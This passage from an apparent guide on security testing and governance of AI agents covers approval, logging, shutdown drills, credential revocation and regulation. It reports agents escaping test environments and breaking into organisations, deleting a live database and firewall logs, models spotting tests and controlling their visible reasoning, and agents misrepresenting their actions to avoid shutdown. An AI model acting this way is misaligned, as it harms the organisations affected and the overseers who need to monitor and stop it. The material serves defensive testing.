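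Both systems test a simplified agent. SIRAJ's environments leave out large codebases, file stores and interactions between several agents. Neither system examines what a real credential permits or whether a debugging screen lets users bypass the model, as one did in IBM's tests. A generated test can show that the agent issued a refund, but someone at the company has to decide whether the employee who requested it was entitled to do so. Automation works best for producing many variations on outcomes people have already decided to forbid.

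### Simulated tools and models that recognise a test

Almost all the figures above come from tests with simulated tools, so they can be too high or too low. An imitation mail service may accept a message that the real one would reject, or lack a feature that an attacker would use. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded in 2.5% of attempts against coding agents and 4.8% against other agents using tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from records of real work and so more closely resembled what the models saw in safety training.

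Unrealistic details can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. It may then behave more cautiously than usual, which makes the result too favourable, or take more risks because it assumes that nothing real is at stake. Apollo Research studies whether AI systems deceive their developers and users. Its *All Governances Papers* includes a recommendation to NIST for more work on ways to handle this "evaluation awareness" in agents.

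A model's written reasoning may reveal that it suspects a test, but a model can also suspect one without mentioning it. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 unusually able to control what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

A tester can run the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare the results. If the agent behaves much better when the signs are present, the tester should distrust that better result. Making a test look real sometimes conflicts with keeping it safe. Reserved domain names prevent accidental messages to real companies, but a model can easily recognise them. Ordinary-looking domains that the tester owns and controls avoid both problems, provided the test network blocks connections to anything else. The tester can also compare test results with logs of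 the agent's everyday work, though attacks may be too rare in those logs to measure.

Sometimes a test result should be reported as inconclusive. Anthropic did this with its evaluation of political influence campaigns because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people instead of real ones. A penetration tester should likewise be willing to mark a result as inconclusive instead of passing it if the test copy of the deployment lacked the live agent's memory or permissions.

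### What a clean result establishes

According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injection in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. If these were 129 independent random samples, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But Anthropic's testers didn't draw the scenarios at random from everything attackers might try, because nobody has such a list. The calculation therefore accounts only for chance within this kind of test, and not for attacks the testers never thought of.

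A clean result shows that the testers failed to cause particular outcomes in one version of the system. That is worth knowing, especially if the same testers found serious problems in similar deployments or in an earlier version. It doesn't show that the agent is secure, or that the result applies to another product using the same model. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical interface without added safeguards, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

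Because results depend so much on the test setup, the report should record the model's exact version, its reasoning setting, the tools and their descriptions, the permissions and any filters. When one of these changes, the part of the report that depends on it is out of date.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model version or reasoning setting | The full set of attacks and everyday tasks |
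| A tool, its description or the software behind it | That tool, and chains that pass through it |
| A credential or permission | What the credential permits, and the map of the blast radius |
| A new source of text, such as a shared inbox | Routes from that source to each forbidden outcome |
| Standing instructions, a filter or an approval rule | The attacks it should stop, and everyday tasks |
| A newly published attack or an incident at a similar company | That attack, fitted to the client's system |

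A model upgrade is a reason to retest an agent even if the new version scores better on public benchmarks, because those benchmarks don't include the company's tools. Some model names always point to the provider's latest version, so the model can change without the company doing anything. Fixing the version number prevents this until the provider retires that version. A company should also set a date for the next test even if nothing has changed, since attackers will have better models by then.

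Retesting a repair by repeating the attack takes more runs than people expect. If an attack originally worked 2% of the time and the developers changed nothing, about 36% of 50-run retests would show no successful attacks. The tester would need 149 consecutive failed attacks to reject a 2% success rate at 95% confidence, and that result would cover only the attack's original wording. If the repair removed the agent's permission to take the action, the tester can confirm it much more quickly by presenting the agent's credential directly to the service and checking that it refuses the action.

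## Testing approval, logging and shutdown

Test reports often recommend that a person approve an agent's riskiest actions. If approval fails, companies rely on reading the logs and switching the agent off. Testers should test these safeguards too, because each depends on what people can see and do when they are busy.

### What the approver sees

The bug-fixing assistant that IBM tested relied on a developer to start it by tagging a bug report and to review the fix it proposed. After the test, Eykholt and colleagues asked the assistant's developers what protection they had put in place. They replied that users who tag a report are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent."

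A project's owner installed the assistant before there was any particular action to approve, so installing it didn't amount to consent for what it did later. The developers did have a point, since the owner chose to use the assistant and nobody wants a prompt for every file it opens. Eykholt and colleagues object that the developers' argument also assumes users understand what an agent might do and can recognise a malicious request. The testers could hide instructions from human readers, so an owner who carefully read every visible word could still have approved an attack. The testers conclude that user approval is "not a reliable security boundary".

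The review of the fix came too late to prevent the worst damage, because the assistant might already have run an attacker's commands on its host. The reviewer would see only the proposed code.

A tester can check an approval step by comparing what the approval screen shows with what the tool receives. For the ticket agent's email, the screen should show the full address and the full text. If the model writes the description on the screen, a misled model can make a harmful action look routine. Ordinary software should therefore build the screen from the tool call. The tester should also change a value in the call after approval and check that the call no longer runs.

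Approvers also need facts that the call doesn't contain. A call to delete all tickets older than two years doesn't show that there are 48,000 of them, or that a lawsuit requires the company to keep some. Software can supply the number, but the approver may have to know about the lawsuit. A tester can ask the usual approvers to predict what will happen if they approve a call, then run it in an isolated copy of the system and compare the result with their predictions.

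### Time to judge, and freedom to refuse

People who receive many requests, nearly all harmless, may start approving them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Suppose a supervisor receives 240 requests a day and needs two minutes to judge each properly. That would take eight hours, so she would have to skim most of them or keep her colleagues waiting.

Recent accounts suggest that people struggle to check what agents do when there is a lot to check. In their 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports testimony to Congress by Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models. Painter said leading AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and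 restrain models in test environments, because there was so much data to review. Claude Code users can also choose not to be asked again about an action, which saves them from repeated prompts but means nobody checks the later actions covered by that choice.

These accounts don't measure how often a tired approver lets a harmful action through, so the tester has to measure it at the client. The approval records show how many requests each person handled, how quickly they answered and how many they refused. A refusal rate near zero could mean that approvers aren't reading the requests, or that the agent rarely asks for anything harmful. To find out which, the tester can, with management's agreement, add requests to the normal flow that look harmful but affect only test records. An approver who refuses 20 out of 20 planted requests could still miss up to about 14% of such requests in the long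 run, at 95% confidence.

The best remedy is usually to ask for fewer approvals. If the harness fixes the recipient of the ticket agent's email, the supervisor doesn't have to check the address and can spend her time on refunds.

Testers should also check what happens when an approver refuses an action. They confirm at the receiving service that the action did not happen, then watch whether the agent tries another tool or keeps asking until someone agrees. If nobody answers, the request should lapse. The six agencies recommend prioritising reviews of cases in which a person refused an action, which would also help to find agents that keep trying after a refusal.

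An approver who is able to refuse an action may not feel free to do so, for example if her manager complains whenever work stalls. Testers can ask approvers when they last refused something and what happened afterwards.

### Keeping the checkers informed

An approval step helps only when the agent asks for approval. Huang's guide for the Cloud Security Alliance includes a category of tests, "Checker-Out-of-the-Loop", for cases where a person or monitoring program needs to step in without being asked. The tests check whether that person or program learns that an agent has exceeded a limit and can still intervene.

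The tester pushes the system past a set limit and records whether an alert arrives, how long it takes, and whether it has enough detail to act on. For the ticket agent, the limit might be 50 customer records an hour. The tester then cuts the usual communication channel or delays the response of the person alerted, to see whether the alert goes to somebody else. If nobody is available, an automatic fallback should take over. Huang also recommends checking whether a long run of false alarms makes monitoring less sensitive to real ones.

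A company could pass the delivery tests and still fail in practice, because an alert can arrive on time without the person on duty understanding it. The guide therefore asks testers to assess whether the explanations let people decide quickly. Recording what the person decided and whether it was right would be even better.

### A wrong payment that no single log explains

The six agencies describe a case in which several agents work together on a task such as approving a payment, and the result is wrong. The planning, retrieval and execution agents each make part of the decision and keep their own records, so it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

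The agencies don't specify the details, but suppose an employee asks the planning agent to settle order 731, for which the company owes £4,500 under a new contract. The planning agent requests the supplier's price from the retrieval agent, which finds an expired contract, and the execution agent pays £5,400.

| Log | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | The employee's request, and a reply giving the price as £5,400 | Which contract the price came from |
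| Retrieval agent | A search for the supplier's price, and the contract it returned | The order number, and the existence of a newer contract |
| Execution agent | An instruction from the planning agent to pay £5,400 | The employee's name, and the reason for the amount |
| Finance system | A valid payment from the execution agent's account | Everything before the payment |

Every entry is true. An investigator could match them by time if this was the only payment under way, but not if the agents were handling 30 at once. Even with a complete sequence, investigators could disagree about the cause. The planning agent didn't request the current price, the retrieval agent didn't search for a newer contract, someone had left the old contract in the folder, and the finance system didn't compare the payment with the order. Correcting any of these could have prevented the error. The agencies recommend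 investigating such cases with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a companion to STPA that looks for causes across the whole system.

Repeating the request may not reproduce the mistake, so the company depends on records made at the time. The agencies recommend unified logs of all exchanges between agents. It also helps if the harness assigns a request number when the employee asks and attaches it to every later call, where the model cannot change it. Each entry should also record the agent, the person it acted for, the credential it used, the version of any document it relied on, and the old and new values of anything it changed.

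To test the logs, the tester stages a wrong payment in an isolated copy of the systems and gives the records to an investigator who didn't see it happen. The investigator works out who asked for the payment, which agent acted, under whose authority, and what changed in each system. The tester compares the answers with private notes and records how long the investigation took. In a harder version, several payments run at once and one system's log is missing.

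### Missing steps, altered records and private data

At the time of IBM's tests, developers didn't always log an agent's intermediate steps, such as its plan and the results it received. According to Eykholt and colleagues, conventional logs would still record what the agent did to its computing environment. An investigator might therefore see that a command ran but not which text led the agent to run it. They add that logging is harder for commercial products, whose work may spread across many machines and services, than for open-source agents that run on one computer.

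Huang's guide has a separate group of traceability tests, which check whether a company can trace every action to a responsible person, service or organisation, even if the agent used inherited or raised permissions or something interfered with the evidence. In one test, the tester has an agent start a process in another tool, then checks whether the logs connect the two. Huang considers this essential but the hardest part, because agents can set off so many kinds of tools and actions.

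Other tests check whether an agent can suppress or alter its own records, and whether anyone would notice. The six agencies recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to the logs. An agent's written reasoning is worth keeping, but the investigator should compare it with records from the services, since the agencies warn that an agent's stated intentions may not match its actions.

A company can also log too much. The agencies warn that long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs that make useful information hard to find. Huang also wants the records to be free of sensitive data. If the ticket agent's log copied every ticket in full, it would give investigators plenty of evidence but also create a second place for a thief to find customers' complaints. A reasonable compromise is to log each ticket's number and version and leave the text in the ticket system, if that system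 keeps old versions.

### Why stopping the model is not enough

Stopping the model prevents new tool calls but doesn't affect work that other programs have already accepted. If the harness has given the mail service 200 emails to send at nine o'clock, the service will send them even if the model has been stopped. Sub-agents may be separate programs that keep running. Stopping the model also doesn't revoke its tokens, so anyone who copied one can keep using it.

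The tester should therefore check each part separately.

| What has to stop | Where it is | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New tool calls | The harness | Stop a long task and watch the services for further calls |
| Sub-agents | Wherever the harness started them | Look for calls under their identities |
| Queued and scheduled actions | The mail service, job scheduler and other integrations | Queue a message to a test mailbox, stop the agent and see whether it arrives |
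| Credentials | The services that issue and accept them | Present each one directly after staff cancel it |
| False information already passed on | Saved memory, and other agents' prompts | Start a new task and search its prompt for a planted phrase |

Staff should confirm that the agent's activity has ended by checking the services it used instead of asking the agent. The six agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

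Huang's possible measures of a test include the time to detect and block unauthorised access and the time to contain a vulnerability. In a shutdown drill, timing should start when the harmful activity begins. Suppose a faulty agent damages six records a minute. Staff take 20 minutes to notice, 15 to find someone with authority to stop it, and one to stop it. The agent damages 216 records in that time. Allowing the person who noticed to stop it would save 90 records, while an instant stop button would save only six.

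Software can act sooner, and the agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. But a false alarm could stop legitimate work, and an attacker might trigger one deliberately, so the tester should also run everyday tasks and count how many the automatic stop interrupts.

### Cancelling credentials everywhere

Credentials can keep working for years after an incident. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the security vendor GitGuardian's finding that 64% of valid secrets discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The figure is for credentials in general, but the reason given in the title, not knowing what will break, applies equally to an agent that shares a key with other software, as the ticket agent does.

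In a drill, the tester asks staff to use only the company's own inventory to cancel every credential the agent holds. The tester measures how long the service keeps accepting each one, then tries any credentials that staff missed. If staff cancel a short-lived token while the longer-lived one that renews it still works, the agent can get a replacement. Because a cancelled token may still work until it expires, the company also needs a way to block the agent's account at the service.

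Deployment software may also restart a stopped agent and give it fresh credentials, so the tester should check again an hour later. An isolated copy is the safest place for the first drill, but it won't show which other programs depend on a live key. Staff can find that out by replacing the key during planned maintenance.

### Undoing the changes

The six agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent system so that staff can return it to behaviour known to be good. This repairs the agent but does not restore the records it changed. After the Replit deletion, people disagreed about whether the data could be recovered, which a rehearsed restoration would have settled beforehand.

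Restoring a backup can also remove too much. Suppose a company copies its database at midnight, an agent starts damaging records at ten in the morning, and staff stop it at three in the afternoon. Restoring the midnight copy would remove the damage along with 15 hours of legitimate work. If the log contains each record's old value, staff can reverse only the agent's changes, though they still have to deal with any record that a colleague has edited since the agent changed it.

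A tester can rehearse recovery by having the agent change some test records, editing a few of them from another account, and asking staff to restore the correct versions. The tester should report how long the restoration took and which records were wrong afterwards. Staff can't undo a sent email, and they may only be able to ask for a payment back. The company has to rely on prevention for actions like these, so their approval step needs the most careful testing.

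### The October 2026 incident practices

The US guidance that defined incidents caused by uninstructed agents, from NIST, NSA and CISA, also recommends ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It advises organisations to prepare by deciding how to respond to particular scenarios and building software that enforces those decisions automatically. They should also be able to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, have criteria for how severe an incident is, and run drills. The later practices include securing the monitoring itself, preserving evidence, strengthening containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government.

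Johnson reports that the guidance also calls for shutdown policies, which state when to take a model or test offline. It recommends that executives be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them about the risks. It warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models under test, and recommends independent outside auditors. The guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped test environments and broken into real organisations' systems.

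The practices are voluntary and mainly for developers and evaluators of highly capable agents, but in its announcement the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation using these systems to adopt them. The drills, the means of terminating an agent quickly and the check before restarting it are useful at almost any scale, including for a company with a ticket agent. Notifying the government about every misdirected email would be excessive, which is one reason to agree on severity levels beforehand.

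*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does ask organisations to create a channel for reports from affected third parties, and one of the ten practices is to coordinate with them. But the practices are voluntary, so victims can't count on an organisation following them. Victims can use the reporting channel only if they notice the intrusion and work out whose agent was responsible. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed.

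A company can cheaply test the channel outsiders use to report problems with its agent. With management's agreement, a tester writes from an outside address as a fictional supplier whose records the agent has changed, and measures how long the message takes to reach someone who can stop the agent.

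## Why the findings become governance decisions

Complaints about an agent and testers' findings both have to reach somebody who can stop it. A report of an ordinary software flaw can go to the developer who wrote the faulty code and can patch it, but findings about agents often have no such obvious recipient.

### The argument

Suppose a tester posing as a customer opens a ticket that accuses the account owner of demanding a bribe. An employee then asks the ticket agent for the usual summary. The agent includes the accusation in the summary and emails it to the account owner, who now knows who accused him and has time to destroy the evidence.

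The company would call this unacceptable, but the tester can't find a defect. The search returned the right customer's tickets, the credentials were valid and narrowly scoped, the summary was accurate, and the email went to the only address the harness allows. Before the company had an agent, a support employee wrote these summaries, and she would probably have taken the accusation to a manager. Her judgment was the only safeguard, and nobody replaced it with a written rule when the agent took over.

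If every part worked as intended, the fault lies in what people allowed or never considered. Somebody then has to decide what the agent may do, for whom, and with whose approval, and somebody has to answer for the outcome. The tester can't settle these questions, because the answers depend on how the company wants to handle complaints about its staff. A developer could quickly write a filter for accusations, but would have to guess who should receive the accusations instead.

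The UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. Bhushan (2026) reports in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. These included an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to trick a maintainer into approving it. No agent had to escape its sandbox to do this. Bhushan concludes that the agent's capability was "simply broader than its intended authority", and contrasts this with OpenAI's models, which had broken through isolation controls.

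### The objection that these are ordinary faults

An engineer could argue that the institute's agents needed a shorter list of permitted websites, and that talk of authority obscures this. Much of the published record supports that view, because it describes technical flaws that could be repaired without a committee decision. IBM's testers got in through a bad command filter and a poorly isolated container. Amazon's package helper failed to check a name properly, and most of the published flaws in MCP software involved poor input checking.

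Calling such faults "governance" can delay repairs and give whoever built the system an excuse, as users' supposed consent did for the developers of IBM's bug-fixing assistant. Eykholt and colleagues point out that cloud services have established ways to divide responsibility between provider and customer, while AI developers often leave security to the model, through ambiguous prompts, or to users who can't fully assess the risks. The label can also hide excess access. A company that has "accepted the risk" of a key that can change every customer record may have avoided finding out what the key is for.

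One way to weigh the objection is to ask what each repair would take away. If a repair removes nothing that a legitimate user needs, developers should just make it. If it removes access that somebody may be using, a person who knows the work has to agree. If the harm comes from the job itself, the company has to decide whether an agent should do that job.

| Finding | What code can fix | What permission to change | What to decide about use |
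|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's bug-fixing assistant ran attackers' commands | The command filter and the container's isolation | Access to other customers' projects | Little, after the repairs |
| The update agent deleted firewall logs | A check on who is asking | Write access to the logs | Little, after the change |
| Replit's agent deleted a live database | Separation of development from live data | Access to live data | Whether an agent may ever change live data unattended |
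| The UK institute's agents acted on the live internet | Limits on outgoing connections | Which sites the exercise may reach | Whether to run such exercises with internet access |
| OpenClaw can act with all its user's rights | A sandbox that is on by default | Rights narrower than the user's | Whether to run it on a machine with sensitive data |
| The ticket agent emailed an accusation to the accused | Little, until somebody sets a rule | Access to complaints about staff | Whether an agent should summarise complaints |

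The objection is largely right about the published cases, since better code or narrower access would have prevented most of the harm in all of them. But those cases are not a fair sample, because researchers tend to publish flaws they can demonstrate in a named product. A company whose agent had sent an accusation to the accused would have no such flaw to report and little reason to tell anyone. So the public record can't show what share of findings need a decision of this kind.

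Good engineering also depends on governance decisions. Eykholt and colleagues recommend that software control each tool according to factors such as the user's identity, the project's owner and the sensitivity of the data. A program can enforce these rules every time, but someone must first decide how sensitive each kind of data is, including complaints about employees.

Developers should repair the code first, and the company should then remove access that nobody needs. Only the risks that remain should go to senior managers, who may otherwise accept a danger that a developer could have removed in an afternoon.

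### One finding from report to closure

In a well-run company, the tester might report the bribery finding by describing the ticket and the email and noting that the agent exceeded no permission. The tester would also raise the open question of who should learn of a complaint about an account owner.

The security team repeats the test and checks that no simpler fault explains the result. It can turn the agent off in an emergency, but it doesn't know how the support desk handles complaints. The head of support does, and she is the agent's business owner, the manager responsible for the work it performs. She decides that complaints about staff should go only to her.

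Her first idea is to stop the agent from reading any complaint. Suppose her team requests 400 summaries a week, and 120 of them concern customers with an open complaint. Nearly all of these complaints are about late deliveries or wrong bills, which the account owner needs to know about before he calls the customer. Perhaps two a week are about the account owner himself. Her idea would leave 120 summaries incomplete to keep two accusations private. Having a person check those 120 instead, at three minutes each, would take six hours a week. She decides to put complaints about staff in a separate category that the agent can't read, and to have people check the 120 summaries until the category is working.

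Security chiefs face the same trade-off with agents in general, according to *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026). Eykholt and colleagues found that companies seldom blocked an agent's action before it happened, because they didn't want to hinder the agent's performance.

The identity team, which manages accounts and permissions, then finds that the ticket system can't hide one category from one account. The supplier says its product works as documented and that finer permissions will arrive in the spring. The company's developers therefore put a small program in front of the ticket system to withhold the new category.

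Some risk remains, because a customer may file an accusation under "billing". The head of support shouldn't accept that risk on her own, since she benefits from the agent's speed while the accuser bears the harm. The decision goes to the risk committee, the senior managers who decide which risks the company will carry. They work from a risk register, a list of known risks that typically gives each one an owner and a planned response. The NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) explains how registers kept for individual systems can feed into senior leaders' picture of risk.

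The committee might accept the remaining risk for six months if people keep checking the summaries. If it refuses, the agent stops writing to account owners. An acceptance needs a named person, an end date and a condition for reopening the decision, such as the first real accusation that gets through. Without an end date, a temporary exception tends to become permanent.

Finally, the tester files new accusations, some under the right category and some under the wrong one, and checks whether they reach the account owner's mailbox. If only the misfiled ones arrive, the company has fixed one problem and accepted another. The record should list the two problems separately, because a reader who sees a single finding marked "closed" will assume that the agent no longer leaks accusations.

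Now suppose nobody owns the agent. The developer in the sales team who built it has left. The security team sends the finding to the head of support, whose staff use the agent but who never agreed to be responsible for it. She passes it to the IT department, which keeps the harness running but has no view on who should see complaints. The identity team won't change the agent's account until someone can say what depends on it. The supplier deals only with the contact named in the contract, the developer who left. The committee receives a risk with no owner and returns it to the security team. Everyone has acted fairly reasonably, but the agent is still emailing accusations to the people accused.

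A company can guard against this by having each agent's credentials lapse, say every three months, unless a named manager renews them. An agent without an owner then stops working. This will sometimes switch off a useful agent, but the company will quickly find out who needs it. Testers can go through the inventory, ask who could turn off each agent today, and call those people to check.

### What official bodies advise and what the law requires

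ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies tell organisations to set out in their policies who is legally accountable for agents and who owns the risks, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. They don't say which role should have that responsibility. They want organisations to begin with well-defined, low-risk tasks, extend an agent's access and independence in stages, and withdraw both after failures. An agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move into riskier work by itself. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it with an agent.

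Many companies will find the limit to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks hard to accept. Read strictly, it would probably exclude the ticket agent, since customers' complaints are often sensitive. But the agencies' guide is advice and can't forbid such uses. Its disclaimer says it is general and shouldn't be treated as legal advice.

NIST isn't a regulator either. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative covers, among other things, how agents from different vendors interact and how to test agents' security and compliance, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NIST is separately planning control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including single agents and groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, the project had produced a concept paper and an outline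 for predictive AI, but the page listed no draft for agents. (The project's new name follows an executive order that tells federal departments to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It doesn't mean the overlays are only for unusually powerful systems.)

Other work is also at an early stage. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on agents' identity and authorisation. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and remedies for them, with comments open until 18 December. A company that wants NIST controls for agents still has to adapt the general ones.

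The EU AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. It has no separate category for agents, and its duties depend largely on what a company uses a system for. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. A company using a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The supplier must design the system to allow human oversight and to resist attempts to exploit its weaknesses.

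The Act as passed in 2024 set most duties for high-risk systems to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so a company needs to check the amended text before relying on either date. The ticket agent is probably not high-risk. But a manager could ask a general office agent to rank job applicants, which could bring the company's use of it under stricter rules without anyone having decided to do that. An owner should therefore list prohibited uses as well as prohibited tools.

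The GDPR, Europe's older data protection law, probably matters more for the ticket agent. It requires companies to secure personal data appropriately and to notify the regulator of many breaches within 72 hours. A company can't avoid these duties by showing that an agent, rather than an employee, sent the email.

| Rule or document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties that depend on the use and the company's role, and staggered starting dates |
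| GDPR | Binding, including for leaks that an agent causes |
| The six agencies' guidance on agents | Advice |
| The October practices on agent incidents | Voluntary |
| NIST's control overlays for agents | Planned, with no draft listed |
| NIST's classification of attacks on agents | Draft, open for comment |

Advice can gain legal force indirectly. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue in *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026) that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and government buyers and insurers to adopt it too. Pillsbury makes a more cautious prediction about procurement, supplier checks and what supervisors in regulated industries will expect. Neither cites a case about agents in which this has happened. A customer can make advice binding much sooner by writing it into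 a contract.

### The March 2026 filings to NIST

In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* asked how to measure and improve the security of agents. More than 930 organisations and individuals had replied by the March deadline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, count over 80 substantive comments.

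The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations wanted it to add guidance on agents to publications that companies already use, such as its AI risk framework and its catalogue of controls. This would spare companies a second set of rules and audits. The technology industry group TechNet also warned that rigid rules could lock in security methods before anyone knows which work best. It cited aviation, where it said regulators had set required outcomes based on risk instead of mandating uniform designs.

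One argument for agent-specific rules is that agents differ from older software. The software association BSA told NIST that agents are hard to control with fixed rules because they behave unpredictably, and that static policies are hard to enforce because agents switch between tools. In *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, written for a group of computing researchers, Mackoul (2026) writes that securing agents is in many ways "fundamentally different" from past cybersecurity challenges.

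The most specific complaint is that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST this, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. If a company's response plan starts only when there is unauthorised access, the bribery email would never trigger it, because the agent was authorised to read the ticket and send the email.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Many of those who wanted to extend existing frameworks also thought agents were a new kind of problem, and the dispute was mostly about how much new material to write. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), NIST's account of the replies, reports wide agreement that the threats are novel and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly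 want agents managed within existing security frameworks, but concede that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA combined the two approaches by linking their incident practices to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework and adding their definition of incidents caused by uninstructed actions. That seems sensible, since most of the response to an incident is the same whoever caused it. But it doesn't close the whole gap. An employee had asked for the summary that contained the accusation, so the email may not count as uninstructed.

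Extending a framework is also harder while it is changing. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its AI risk framework for public comment. Without waiting for the final version, a tester can link each finding to the controls a client already uses, so that it enters the client's normal process. The report can also name the person who has to decide.

### Who benefits from each description

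Vendors often describe agent security as a problem that their own products solve. In its filing, Okta, which sells identity management, called for agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, proposed a security centre that learns how agents normally behave and isolates suspicious ones. Two industry coalitions, one devoted to identity, also submitted comments, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

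Identity vendors have a lot at stake because every other firm may have to build around whichever design NIST chooses. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that the winner could gain a lasting advantage, though they don't think one firm is likely to dominate the process at present, since the filers work on many different parts of agent systems. ACT, an association of app makers, separately cautioned NIST against guidance that assumes small developers have the resources of a very large company.

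Security firms also gain when customers distrust the protections built into AI products. Alspach (2026) reports in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* that executives at security vendors and resellers said businesses can no longer assume those protections will be enough. The tests described earlier support this claim. The executives also acknowledged that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced hacking models.

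AI developers and platform providers have the opposite interest. If a failure is caused by permissions, the customer who granted them is responsible, and the provider has nothing to patch. Trade associations that ask for voluntary guidance also spare their members the cost of compulsory rules. Some descriptions of the problem reflect an organisation's speciality more than a product it sells. FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from a national security think tank, compares prompt injection to "reflexive control", a Cold War tactic for tricking opponents into acting against their own interests.

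Separate identities for agents would solve real problems with shared keys and unclear logs, even though the vendors recommending them have an interest in the sale. A client can test a vendor's claims by asking which findings in the client's own report the product would have prevented. In the case of the bribery email, the log would have shown that the ticket agent sent the accusation, but the account owner would still have received it.
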